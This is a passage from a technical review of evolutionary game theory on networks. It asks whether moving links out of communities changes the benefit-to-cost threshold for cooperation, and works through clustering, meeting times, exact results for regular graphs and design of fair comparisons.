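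The first finding is a reason for a designer to move links out of communities, since doing so usually reduces clustering. The second, about community size, agrees with Pires and Broom's result that smaller communities do better, but it is not a reason to add links between them. Overlap between neighbourhoods does not obviously explain the second finding. In a community of 20 where everyone has eight neighbours, all inside it, two members share about three neighbours on average (8 × 7/19). In a community of 200 they share about 0.3. If overlap were the only thing that mattered, larger communities should have done better.

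### How a defector exploits a cluster

According to the argument from shared neighbours, a defector earns T from each cooperator it is linked to. If members of a group of cooperators have neighbours in common, one defector can be linked to several of them and earn more than any of them do. They then copy the defector.

Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, worked this out for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their game is the donation game with mutual cooperation set to 1, so a defector earns T from a cooperator, who gets 1 − T in return. Suppose a cooperator has x cooperating neighbours, a nearby defector has y, and both have k neighbours in total. The cooperator earns more if

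x + (k − x)(1 − T) > yT

which simplifies to T < k/(k − n), where n = x − y. Since T is above 1, the cooperator needs at least one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has.

Take T = 1.1 (a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11) and eight neighbours per player. Three cooperators form a chain, with the middle one linked to the other two, and everyone else defects. The middle cooperator earns 2 from its partners and loses 0.1 to each of its six defecting neighbours, which leaves 1.4. Each of the other two earns 0.3. What happens next depends on whether the three cooperators share any defecting neighbours:

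| | No defecting neighbours in common | A row on a square lattice with eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Best-paid cooperator | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cooperators touched by the best-paid defector | 1 | 3 |
| Best-paid defector | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| If everyone copies their best-paid neighbour | Cluster grows to 9 | Cluster disappears |

In the first case, the middle cooperator earns more than anyone near it, so its six defecting neighbours copy it. In the second, the defector directly above the middle of the row is a neighbour of all three cooperators, and all three copy it. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman estimate the chance of avoiding overlap in a large random network at about 1 − 3k²/N, which is 98 per cent for 10,000 players with eight neighbours each.

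So moving links out of communities should protect small clusters of cooperators, but not necessarily larger ones. On the lattice, each cooperator in a 2 × 2 block like the one in May's model earns 2.5 in this game, while the best-placed defector beside it earns 2.2, so the block grows. Here density helps the cooperators more than the defector. With a stronger temptation, the block has to be larger. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) cites earlier analysis of the standard temptation game, in which defectors cannot invade a block of at least 3 × 3 cooperators even when T is between 5/3 and 8/3. A defector at the side of a 3 × 3 block touches three members and earns 3T, but the cooperator in the centre, which is linked to all the others, earns 8, which is more than 3T in this range.

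Which of these effects is stronger depends on how many players cooperate at the start. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman began with ordered networks and raised or lowered their clustering through degree-preserving swaps. When half of the players cooperated at the start, ordered networks ended up with more cooperators than completely random ones. When only a tenth did, cooperation survived in fewer runs on the ordered networks. This makes sense because a given square of four players has a 1 in 16 chance of being all cooperators in the first case and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the second.

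Even with many cooperators at the start, cooperation did not rise or fall steadily with clustering. Jiang and Perc's players also started as half cooperators and half defectors, which gives a dense network the best chance of containing blocks of cooperators from the start. Other cooperators nearby can also harm a block. A defector that touches two members of a 2 × 2 block and one cooperator outside it earns 3.3, compared with the block's 2.5.

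### Triangles and longer loops

Players' neighbourhoods in a community can overlap in two ways. When two players who share a neighbour are linked to each other, the three form a triangle. If they are not linked, they may share a second neighbour, which creates a loop of four. Moving links out of a community usually breaks up both triangles and loops of four, but the two affect cooperation differently.

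Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, compared networks in which every player has four neighbours. One was a random network with almost no short loops. Another consisted of triangles joined at random, with each player belonging to two of them. They used the temptation game with a noisy copying rule, under which players sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less. At low noise, cooperation survived at higher temptation on the network of triangles than on the others. Above a certain noise level, the network with almost no short loops supported cooperation best.

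Their explanation depends on where a defector gains an advantage. Each cooperator in a triangle earns 2 from the other two, while a defector beside the triangle touches only one of them and earns T. Cooperation can then spread from triangle to triangle along the branches of a tree. It stops where two branches meet, because a defector there touches a cooperator from each branch and earns 2T, which is more than 2. Branches can meet only if the network has a loop longer than a triangle. This is why the randomly joined triangles did better than a lattice made of the same triangles, where such loops are common.

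According to this work, the best design would keep the triangles and remove the longer loops. Moving links out of a community does not do that alone, as the eight-player network from the start shows. Each player has three neighbours and so is a shared neighbour for three pairs of players, which makes 24 cases of sharing in total. Degree-preserving swaps can't change that number. All 24 cases involve linked pairs in the two separate groups and unlinked pairs in the cube. The swaps have removed every triangle but left plenty of loops of four. In a larger network with random links between many communities, the same amount of sharing would be spread thinly over many pairs, and a defector would seldom be linked to two members of a small cluster.

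This argument may not hold if payoffs have very little influence on copying. In *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient*, Morita (2015) used an approximation for that case, where every player has the same number of neighbours, and found that clustering had no effect on the share of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

Hubs can reverse the effect of overlap. *Supercooperation in Evolutionary Games on Correlated Weighted Networks* (2012) reports simulations of two hubs with varying numbers of shared neighbours. When the hubs shared few or none, each hub's neighbourhood tended to keep its own strategy. Cooperation could spread from one hub to the other when they shared more, but at around 13 shared neighbours a cooperating hub lost its advantage. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, found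 that clustering helps cooperation in networks with hubs, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues found the opposite in networks where every node has the same number of neighbours.

Xie, Cui and Lin (2012) tested the role of hubs in *Structural heterogeneity mediates the effect of community structure on cooperation*. They built community networks with a limit on how many links any player could have, and varied the limit. When the limit kept players' numbers of links similar, communities lowered cooperation. As the numbers became more unequal, communities began to raise cooperation, and the increase grew with the inequality.

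## The case that communities as such make no difference

The simulations so far conflict on where a designer should place links. For the donation game on connected regular networks, with death–birth updating and weak selection, an exact result shows that the position of the links does not matter. The result follows most easily from a method for networks of any shape that Allen, Lippner and colleagues developed in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016).

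### Tracing strategies backwards

Suppose first that payoffs have no influence. Under death–birth updating, a random player then gives up its strategy and copies a randomly chosen neighbour. That neighbour had earlier copied one of its own neighbours, and so on. Tracing a strategy back in time therefore gives a random walk on the network.

If two players' trails meet, both players got their strategy from the same earlier player, so their strategies must be the same. Players whose trails meet quickly will therefore agree most of the time.

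The meeting time τᵢⱼ measures this. Put one walker at node i and another at node j. At each step, pick one of the two walkers at random and move it to a random neighbour of the node it occupies. τᵢⱼ is the average number of steps until they meet. It is 0 if i and j are the same node, and otherwise

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ (average of τₖⱼ over i's neighbours k) + ½ (average of τᵢₖ over j's neighbours k)

The 1 is for the step a walker has just taken, and the other terms average over the places it may have gone. There is one equation for every pair of players, and on a connected network the equations have exactly one solution.

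Allen and colleagues prove that the meeting time τᵢⱼ also describes the process forwards in time. If one cooperator starts at a random node among defectors and players copy at random until all have the same strategy, players i and j have different strategies for exactly τᵢⱼ updates on average.

### From meeting times to a threshold

When a player gives up its strategy, its neighbours compete to be copied, so a player's rivals are its neighbours' neighbours, two steps away. If payoffs influence copying slightly, cooperation spreads when cooperators earn more than their rivals on average.

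Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times between the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. (The walk starts at a player chosen with probability proportional to its number of neighbours.) Let H be the average number of updates before everyone agrees. Allen and colleagues explain their condition by comparing two incomes, with payoffs averaged over neighbours:

| | Pays c during | Receives b during | Income |
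|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator | all H updates | H − t₁, while its neighbours cooperate | b(H − t₁) − cH |
| A rival two steps away | H − t₂, while it cooperates too | H − t₃, while its own neighbours cooperate | b(H − t₃) − c(H − t₂) |

The rival's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, which is how t₃ comes in. H cancels when we compare the incomes, and the cooperator earns more if b(t₃ − t₁) > c × t₂. The threshold ratio is therefore

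(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

Here t₂ is the extra time for which a cooperator bears the cost while its rival does not, and t₃ − t₁ is the extra time for which a cooperator has cooperating neighbours while its rival does not. Cooperation needs a large benefit if t₃ − t₁ is small.

Sometimes there is no advantage, as in a star, where the only links connect one hub to every other player. Walks of one step and of three steps both join the hub to some other player, so t₃ equals t₁, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

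### Why the position of links drops out

Suppose every player has k neighbours. The calculation needs one more quantity, the remeeting time. If two walkers start at the same node and one of them moves away, this is the average time until they meet again, counting that first move.

Averaged over all nodes, the remeeting time is N, the number of players. On a regular network, two independent walkers spend equal time in each of the N² possible combinations of positions in the long run. In N of these combinations they are at the same node, so they are together for 1/N of the time, or once every N steps on average. The three meeting times follow:

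- **t₁ = N − 1.** When one of two walkers leaves a shared node, they are at neighbouring nodes after one step. So N = 1 + t₁.
- **t₂ = N − 2.** When one of two walkers at neighbouring nodes moves, they are at the ends of a two-step walk. So t₁ = 1 + t₂.
- **t₃ = N + N/k − 3.** Put two walkers at the ends of a two-step walk and move one of them, so that they are at the ends of a three-step walk. The average time from the start is now 1 + t₃. It would equal t₂, except that a two-step walk returns to its starting point with probability 1/k. In those cases the walkers were already together, and the move has separated them for another N steps on average. So 1 + t₃ = t₂ + N/k.

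Putting these into the formula gives

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

The threshold depends only on the number of players and the number of neighbours each has. The derivation assumes that the network is connected and that everyone has k neighbours, but it never uses the position of a link. Triangles don't affect the threshold either, although they mattered a great deal in the simulations. A walk needs three steps to go round a triangle, so triangles would first appear in t₄, which is not part of the threshold.

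In this case the remeeting time can differ from node to node, although Allen and colleagues write that it is N at every node. In *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, McAvoy (2026) gives the example of the Frucht graph, a network of 12 players with three neighbours each and no symmetry. These differences don't change the threshold, because a two-step walk returns with the same probability 1/k from every node, so only the average remeeting time matters.

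The two connected versions of the eight-player network, one with a single swap and the other a cube, show what communities do change. Solving the equations for every pair of players gives:

| | After one swap | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity Q | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Meeting time, linked players in the same group | 6.5 on average | 7 |
| Meeting time, linked players in different groups | 9.4 | 7 |
| t₁ (average over all links) | 7 | 7 |
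| t₂ | 6 | 6 |
| t₃ | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| Threshold ratio | 9 | 9 |

In the network with stronger communities, linked players agree more often if they are in the same group and less often if they are in different groups. So a community does surround its members with like-minded neighbours, but the extra disagreement across its border exactly cancels this effect in the average.

The same holds for populations of any size. With 100 players and ten neighbours each, the threshold is 98/8 = 12.25, whether nine links in ten lie inside groups of 20 or all the links are scattered at random. Selection can favour cooperation only if each player is linked to fewer than half of the population (N > 2k). When N is very large, the threshold is close to k.

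### The rule b/c > k and its proof

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the large-population condition for cooperation, b/c > k, in 2006, before the exact theory was developed. They used pair approximation, which tracks how often linked pairs have the same or different strategies and ignores patterns among larger groups. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) explains that this method assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone and no triangles. Networks with strong communities usually have many triangles, so the 2006 argument could not settle the designer's question.

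Yu-Ting Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, closed the gap. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the 2007 simulations.) The theorem covers every finite, connected, regular network, with or without triangles. If n cooperators start at random positions, the probability that cooperation takes over is

n/N + w × [k n(N − n)/(2N(N − 1))] × [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)] + a remainder of order w²

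where w is the strength of selection and players add up their payoffs. The first term is the probability without selection. The sign of the last bracket decides whether selection helps, and it changes at the threshold derived above. Because n does not appear in that bracket, the threshold is the same for one cooperator as for fifty, as long as their positions are random.

Many simulations use the temptation T, so it helps to translate. Allen and colleagues show that in the temptation game, selection makes cooperation more likely than defection to take over from a single player if T is below

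σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1)

For 100 players with ten neighbours each, σ is 13.25/11.25, or about 1.18. For a very large network in which each player has k neighbours, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is 1.29 with eight neighbours. These limits do not depend on communities either.

### Strong ties and islands

One of Allen and colleagues' own results looks like evidence for communities. They divide a population into islands. Everyone in the population is linked to everyone else, but links between islands have a weight m below 1. Players interact with and copy each other in proportion to these weights. Cooperation does best when the islands are the same size and m is close to zero.

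With 100 players on ten islands of ten and links of weight m between islands, m = 1 gives a completely mixed population, in which selection never favours cooperation. As m falls towards zero, the threshold falls to about 10.8. The links between islands then hardly count, so each player's effective neighbours drop from 99 to nine. The regular-network formula with N = 100 and k = 9 also gives 10.8, whether or not the network has communities. The islands therefore help by reducing the number of effective neighbours.

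Allen and colleagues measure the number of effective neighbours by the chance that a neighbour you pick in proportion to the weights would pick you back. The threshold in a large network is about 1 divided by this chance. Suppose every player has ten neighbours and one tie is three times as strong as the others. The threshold is then (3 + 9)²/(3² + 9) = 8, compared with 10 if all ties are equal. Again, it makes no difference whether the strong ties are within communities or between them.

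### When players have different numbers of neighbours

Real networks are rarely regular. The formula t₂/(t₃ − t₁) still holds, but the three times no longer reduce to N and k. For large networks, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, in *Evolution of Cooperation on Large Networks with Community Structure*, found an approximation that is nearly as simple. They replace each node's remeeting time with a single common value, which gives

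(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2r)/(N/μ₁ − 2r), with r = μ₂/μ₁²

Here μ₁ is the average number of neighbours and μ₂ is the average of the squared number of neighbours. The ratio r is 1 if everyone has the same number of neighbours, in which case the formula reduces to the exact one, and it grows as the numbers become more unequal. In a very large network where r stays moderate, the threshold is close to the average number of neighbours.

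To test the approximation, Fotouhi and colleagues generated 10,000 networks of 100 to 500 players from each of ten models and solved the meeting-time equations exactly. Seven of the models produce networks with hubs, and two produce communities. The approximate thresholds were very close to the exact ones for all ten models.

They then applied the approximation to the stochastic block model, a standard model of random networks with communities. Each player joins one of m groups at random. Two players are linked with probability p if they are in the same group and q if they are in different groups. The approximation needs only the mean and variance of the number of neighbours, which can be calculated from p, q, m and N.

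Consider 1,000 players in ten communities, with 20 neighbours per player on average. In one version, 15 of these are inside the player's community and 5 outside. In the other, links join players at random:

| | 15 inside, 5 between | Links at random |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| q | 0.0056 | 0.020 |
| Modularity Q | about 0.65 | about 0 |
| Variance of the number of neighbours | 17.7 | 19.6 |
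| r | 1.044 | 1.049 |
| Threshold ratio | 20.83 | 20.83 |

The thresholds differ only in the third decimal place. Turning the first version into the second requires moving about 6,500 of the 10,000 links, but this makes no practical difference here because the total number of links stays the same and no hubs appear.

Fotouhi and colleagues stress that sparse links between dense communities can rescue cooperation, which sounds more favourable to communities. In their example, 100 players form two groups, and p is 0.8. Each group on its own has about 50 players with about 39 neighbours each, too many for selection ever to favour cooperation. If a few links join the groups, the threshold becomes about 200. With four groups instead of two, it is about 33.

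Cooperation requires N to exceed 2k. Joining the groups rescues it by doubling or quadrupling the population it can spread through, while barely changing each player's number of neighbours. The rescue fails once q passes about 0.2 for two groups or 0.4 for four, the values at which the average player has links to half the population. Since p stays at 0.8 while q rises, the total number of links also rises, and the extra links cause the failure. A designer who starts with a connected network and a fixed number of links can't rescue cooperation this way.

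Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, reached a similar result using pair approximation. The analysis covers very large networks in which few links run between communities and all players in the same community have the same number of neighbours. Under death–birth updating, cooperation prevails if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above the average number of neighbours. For example, if half the players have three neighbours and the other half have five, a ratio above 4 is enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the true threshold may be lower.

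### Checking a particular network

An approximation based on players' numbers of neighbours gives the same answer for every network with the same numbers, so it cannot detect any effect of where the links are placed. The exact theory shows that placement can matter. Among the 112 connected networks of six players, Allen and colleagues found some with the same list of neighbour numbers but different thresholds.

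Until recently, such checks were hard for networks of realistic size. A network of 1,000 players has 499,500 pairs, each with its own equation. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes a number of operations that grows with the sixth power of the number of players. Wang, Li and Szolnoki write that a personal laptop does not have enough memory to do this for about 1,000 players.

McAvoy's algorithm removes this obstacle. The equations would be a standard matrix problem, solvable in about N³ operations, except that two walkers at the same node must have a meeting time of zero. McAvoy treats the corrections at the N nodes as unknowns and solves for them separately, which takes about N⁴ operations in practice and memory for only a few N × N tables. On a laptop, a standard sparse solver took 366 seconds for 150 players. The new algorithm took 7 seconds for 1,000 players and 26 minutes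 for 4,000. The code is public, so a designer can compute the threshold before and after any proposed change.

Rounding errors are a particular risk when studying communities, because they are worst in networks of dense clusters with only a few links between them, where communities are strongest.

McAvoy used the algorithm to compare an e-mail network of 986 people, with about 33 contacts each, with 100 versions rewired by degree-preserving swaps, which keep each person's number of contacts the same. The real network's threshold was about 5 per cent higher than those of all 100 rewired versions, so rewiring helped cooperation slightly. As in the eight-player network, the communities need not be the cause, because the swaps also remove triangles. "No difference" is therefore an approximation when people have unequal numbers of neighbours.

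### Where the cooperators start

The exact result for regular networks assumes that the first cooperators appear at random positions. Richter (2018), in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios*, tested fixed positions on regular networks of 8 to 14 players, using up to 10,000 networks for each combination of size and number of neighbours. With one cooperator, all networks of the same size and number of neighbours gave the same condition for cooperation. With two or more, the condition varied between networks and could be easier or harder to meet than the general one.

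Starting positions can even determine whether selection can favour cooperation at all. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) gives the example of eight players with four neighbours each. Selection can never favour a single cooperator there, because there are exactly twice as many players as neighbours per player, but it can favour several cooperators in certain positions if the benefit of cooperation is large enough.

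This matters for communities because cooperation may well begin inside one of them. For the donation game, the formula that Richter uses can be rearranged to

(b/c)* = [N x(1 − x) − u]/[(N/k) x(1 − x) − u − v]

where x is the share of cooperators at the start. The term u is the chance that a random player cooperates while a random neighbour of that player defects. The term v is the chance that, of two neighbours picked independently from the same player's neighbourhood, the first cooperates and the second defects. Both are small if cooperators begin in a tight cluster, and this lowers the threshold.

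If all four players in group A of the eight-player network start as cooperators and group B starts as defectors, the threshold is about 4.1 after one swap and 6.6 in the cube. It is 9 in both networks when starting positions are random. Moving links out of the communities therefore raises the threshold for cooperators who start together.

In large networks, the effect nearly disappears, because N grows while u and v remain below 1. Suppose 1,000 players have exactly 20 neighbours each, in ten communities of 100, and one whole community cooperates at the start. The threshold is about 20.3 if each player has 15 links inside their community and 20.8 if the links are random, so dissolving the communities would raise it by about half a point.

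### A threshold is not a cooperation level

Two networks with the same threshold can have very different numbers of cooperators in a simulation. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* compares a square lattice with a random regular network, both with eight neighbours per player, in the temptation game. At T = 1.6, cooperators make up about 43 per cent of players on the lattice, but of the order of 0.1 per cent on the random network. Under weak selection and death–birth updating, the two networks would have the same threshold at equal size.

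Wang, Li and Szolnoki show why the measures give different results. On a lattice of 10,000 players with T = 1.7, they ran death–birth updating at two strengths of selection. At strength 0.01, the strategies drifted almost at random until one took over, which the theory describes well. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors settled into a lasting mixture with changing patterns.

Weak selection need not be negligible, however. Allen and colleagues simulated four networks of 100 players in which cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5 per cent, about the reduction measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast, and their predicted thresholds remained accurate. But the remainder term in Yu-Ting Chen's theorem depends on the network, so a strength of selection that counts as weak on one network may be too strong on another whose players have the same number of neighbours. Neither result shows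 how strong selection can get before communities begin to matter.

The threshold also depends on the update rule. Yu-Ting Chen's theorem covers imitation updating, under which a player may keep its own strategy instead of copying a neighbour. For 100 players with ten neighbours each, the threshold rises from 12.25 to about 15.1, and in a very large network it is k + 2. Where the links are placed still does not matter. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) reports that under birth–death updating, weak selection does not favour cooperation on any regular network whose links all have equal weight, so rearranging the links cannot help as long as the network stays regular.

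Finally, the result is about two-player games. In a public goods game, a player and all its neighbours contribute to a common pot, and groups that share members overlap. Wang, Li and Szolnoki report that the exact threshold for this game on regular networks depends on the clustering coefficient. In group games, moving links out of a community can therefore change the threshold by changing the clustering, even when everyone keeps the same number of neighbours.

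## The number of links and their place

Exact theory answers the designer's question only for regular networks. In other networks, both the number of links and their positions can change the threshold, and many studies vary both at once. Moving a link means cutting one and adding another, so it helps to know the separate effects of cutting and adding.

### Cutting or adding one link

Meng and Masuda computed the threshold before and after changing a single link, for one link after another, in nine networks. Four came from random models and had 100 players with about six neighbours each. The other five record contacts among members of a karate club, weaver birds, sparrows, lizards and dolphins. They describe three of the nine in detail:

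| Network | Players | Links | Cuts that raised the threshold | Doubled links that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment (has hubs) | 100 | 291 | 0 of 291 | 74 of 291 |
| Two random communities | 100 | 306 | 1 of 306 | 7 of 306 |
| Dolphins | 62 | 159 | 2 of 150 | 23 of 159 |

(They tested 150 of the dolphins' 159 links, presumably because cutting any of the other nine would have split the network.)

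Cutting a link nearly always made cooperation easier. The effect of adding one was less predictable. In the preferential-attachment network, a new link between any of the 4,659 unlinked pairs raised the threshold for cooperation. In the dolphin network, many of the 1,732 possible new links raised it, but many others lowered it. The network with two communities gave similar results.

If only the number of links mattered, moving one would not change the threshold for cooperation. With 100 players and six neighbours each, the formula for regular networks gives a threshold of 6.68. Cutting one of the 300 links lowers the average number of neighbours to 5.98 and the threshold to about 6.66, and adding a link anywhere else brings the threshold back to 6.68. Moving a link can therefore help cooperation only if its new place is better than its old one.

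Meng and Masuda do not report whether the best link to cut tends to lie inside a community or between two. They checked community membership only for the three links in the table whose removal raised the threshold. All three were inside a community, and each had one end at a player with just two neighbours. This is weak evidence for protecting links inside communities, because about nine in ten links in the network with two communities are inside one.

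In Meng and Masuda's data, the best links to cut are largely those between well-connected players. They developed a faster method that estimates how the threshold responds to a tiny change in each link's weight, then used it to choose five links to cut, one after another, in six networks of 60 to 300 players. They compared this with a simple rule that cuts the link whose two ends have the most neighbours in total. Their method lowered the threshold by only 1 to 5 per cent more than the simple rule did.

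This leaves little room for a separate community effect but doesn't rule one out. The faster method is approximate, and it identified the best single link to cut in only two of the three networks in the table. It was much worse at predicting the effect of adding links, which is the part of a move that the designer most needs to predict. Its predictions correlated strongly and positively with the true effects of additions in only three of the nine networks, and Meng and Masuda do not know why.

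The last column of the table shows the effect of doubling the weight of an existing link. This adds as much weight to the network as a new link does, but it usually helped cooperation. In the preferential-attachment network, every new link raised the threshold, whereas 217 of the 291 doublings lowered it. A new link spreads a player's interactions over more neighbours, while a doubled link concentrates them on one. The total amount of interaction is therefore not enough to predict the threshold.

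### Joining two groups

Adding links usually harms cooperation, but one extra link can make cooperation possible where it was impossible before. In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) used the exact meeting-time method to study what happens when groups that are bad for cooperation are joined.

In a group of n players who are all linked to each other, the threshold is −(n − 1). A negative threshold means that no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Selection can instead favour spite, in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to harm its neighbours. Joining two such groups by a single link makes the threshold positive and very close to n². For two groups of ten, it is 99.9.

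This seems to contradict the result that only the numbers of players and neighbours matter, because the one extra link changes the number of neighbours for just two players. But it also doubles the population, the same effect that rescued cooperation in the sparsely linked groups of the last section. Putting N = 2n and k = n − 1 into the formula for regular networks gives

(b/c)* = (2n − 2)/(2n/(n − 1) − 2) = (n − 1)²

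which is 81 for two groups of ten. The difference between 81 and 99.9 reflects the extra link and the two players who now have ten neighbours.

Fotouhi and colleagues add a link, whereas the designer has to move one. The two groups of four from the earlier example show how much this matters. Solving the meeting-time equations gives:

| Change to the two separate groups | Total links | Links between | Threshold ratio |
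|---|---|---|---|
| Add A1–B1 | 13 | 1 | 15.8 |
| Move A1–A2 to A1–B1 | 12 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Swap A1–A2 and B1–B2 for A1–B1 and A2–B2 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Make a second swap (the cube) | 12 | 4 | 9 |

All four changes connect the groups, but moving links gives a lower threshold than adding one. The differences are large because these players have nearly half the population as neighbours, close to the limit beyond which selection can never favour cooperation.

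The same reasoning explains a ring of L fully linked groups of n members, in which one member of each group is linked to a member of each neighbouring group. Fotouhi and colleagues found a threshold of about nL/(L − 2) when the groups are large. The formula for regular networks gives the same expression if N is Ln and k is n − 1. For four groups of 20, their exact value is 35.9, and the regular formula gives 35.3. A designer could build the regular version by moving links, removing one link inside each group and linking each of its two ends to a neighbouring group.

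### Go-betweens

Population size cannot explain all of the results. Fotouhi and colleagues also connected two groups through brokers, extra players who belong to neither group. With one broker between the groups, the threshold is about (2/5)n². With two brokers in a row, it drops to about 4n. For groups of 100, their formulas give these approximate values:

| Arrangement | Threshold ratio |
|---|---|
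| One group alone | never favoured |
| Two groups, one direct link | 10,000 |
| Two groups, one broker | 4,030 |
| Two groups, one broker who has one other neighbour | 405 |
| Two groups, two brokers in a row | 360 |
| Ring of four groups, direct links | 195 |

The version with two brokers has 202 players, who have 98 neighbours each on average. If the threshold depended only on these two numbers, it would be about 3,300, nine times the true value.

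A likely explanation is the strength of ties, which Allen and colleagues measure as the chance that a neighbour you pick would pick you back. A single broker has one neighbour in each group, and each of them has 100 neighbours, so the broker's choice is returned only 1 time in 100. With two brokers, each picks the other with probability one half, so the chance of a returned choice is at least one in four. Giving a single broker one more neighbour, who has no other links, has a similar effect because that neighbour always picks the broker back. These strong ties are located where a cooperating group and a defecting group would meet.

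A designer can't get this result by moving links between existing members. Suppose two fully linked groups of 101 each turn one member into a broker. The two brokers together give up 198 links and need only one of them to connect to each other. The remaining groups of 100 are already full, so almost all of the other 197 links would have to run between the groups, and the network would no longer have a narrow bridge with two brokers.

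### Joining two stars

Stars show the largest improvement. Selection never favours cooperation on a single star, but the threshold is 5/2 when a link joins the hubs of two large stars of equal size, and 3 when the link runs from one hub to an outer player of the other star.

The supplement to the paper derives both values, but its summary table matches them to the wrong joins. It lists 5/2 for a hub linked to a leaf (an outer player) and 3 for a leaf linked to a leaf. A new link between two leaves makes them a chain of two go-betweens connecting the hubs, for which Fotouhi and colleagues' own formula gives 14/5. Allen and colleagues also give 3 for stars joined "via two leaves", which fits that formula only if the two leaves merge into one player.

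Doubling the population cannot explain why joining two stars helps cooperation, because cooperation fails on a single star of any size. All the leaves of a star receive the same benefit from the hub, so a leaf that cooperates earns less than one that defects. When two hubs are linked, a defecting hub that changes strategy can copy either one of its own leaves or the other hub. If the other star cooperates, its hub earns nearly b − c, while the defecting leaves earn 0. If a go-between sits between the hubs, the defecting hub can copy the go-between but not the far hub. The go-between earns only b/2 − c when it and the far hub cooperate, which fits the higher threshold of 3.

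These joins also cannot be made with a fixed number of links. Two stars with n leaves each have 2n + 2 players and 2n links, but connecting that many players takes at least 2n + 1 links. Cutting any link in a star leaves a player with no neighbours.

### The same number of links in different places

To isolate the effect of where links are placed, we need to compare networks with the same number of players and links. Fotouhi and colleagues calculated and simulated one suitable case, five stars with 20 leaves each, whose hubs are linked in a ring. It has 105 players and 105 links. The obvious comparison is a plain ring of 105 players, each linked to the player on either side, which also has 105 links.

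| | Plain ring | Ring of five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 105 | 105 |
| Links | 105 | 105 |
| Average number of neighbours | 2 | 2 |
| Triangles | 0 | 0 |
| Q, with five communities of 21 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Most neighbours any player has | 2 | 22 |
| Threshold ratio | 2.04 | 1.84 |

The plain ring's communities are arcs of 21 consecutive players. The plain ring and the ring of stars have equally strong communities, as measured by Q, but different thresholds. They differ in their distribution of neighbours. With more and larger stars, the gap between their thresholds widens, and the threshold of the ring of stars approaches 1.5.

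The threshold for cooperation is rarely below the average number of neighbours. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, generated from ten different models. Cooperation became harder as the average number of neighbours rose, and eventually impossible. Selection could favour cooperation in 71 per cent of the networks, and in those the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours. Thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average, so they depend on how the links are arranged as well as how many there are.

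Extra links can help cooperation even inside a single group. When Allen and colleagues linked the leaves of a large star in pairs, the threshold fell from infinity to 8. Linking all the leaves in a circle took twice as many new links and gave a threshold of about 7.7. The rule that fewer links are better is a good one for a typical network, but it fails for a star.

### Comparisons that mix the two

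Several of Fotouhi and colleagues' other results appear to favour either communities or links between them, but most come from comparisons that change more than the position of links. They found, for example, that selection favours cooperation more easily in whole friendship networks than in their separate communities. In a karate club with 34 members, the two communities have thresholds of 14.5 and 11.5 on their own, compared with 7.5 for the whole club. Among 24 fourth-grade pupils, selection could never favour cooperation in either community alone, while the whole class has a threshold of 41. Splitting a network into its communities cuts the links between them but also shrinks the population, just as joining two groups enlarges it.

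They also generated 100,000 networks from a standard test model for communities and a million from the stochastic block model, all with 100 players. Networks with higher modularity had lower thresholds on average. But modularity would look helpful even if it had no effect of its own, because they drew the models' settings at random, so the number of links varied widely. In the earlier example of two groups of 50 with p = 0.8, raising q from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers Q from about 0.39 to near 0, but it also raises the average number of neighbours from about 44 to about 79, which is too many for selection ever to favour cooperation.

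To test whether their results hold under some disorder, they rewired each link with a given probability, keeping the number of links fixed. The median ratio between the new and old thresholds stayed fairly close to 1, which suggests that the position of links matters little in most of their networks. This check is the nearest they come to the designer's question, but they let players' degrees change and rewired links at random instead of deliberately moving them out of communities.

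### What a fair test must hold constant

To find out what communities do by themselves, an experimenter has to hold five things constant:

- The total number of links, because cutting links usually lowers the threshold wherever they are. Chen and colleagues' runs with a changing total show the same tendency in simulations.
- Each player's degree, because the ring of stars does better than the plain ring with the same total.
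- The number of players, because two groups joined together form a larger population than either one alone.
- Connectedness, because the first link between separate pieces has an effect that later links don't.
- If possible, the number of triangles, which can change the cooperation level in simulations even where the threshold stays the same.

The main studies so far compare as follows:

| Study | Total links | Each player's degree | Players | Connected throughout | Triangles |
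|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Masuda, cutting one link | changes | changes for two players | same | yes | can change |
| Fotouhi and colleagues, joining two groups | changes | changes for two players | changes | no | same |
| Chen and colleagues, links placed inside or between | same | similar on average | same | yes | not reported |
| Jiang and Perc, moving links from one group | same | changes | same | not at p = 0 | not reported |
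| McAvoy, rewiring an e-mail network | same | same | same | yes | changes |

Degree-preserving swaps automatically satisfy the first three conditions. The experimenter must check connectedness after each swap, since a swap can split a network.

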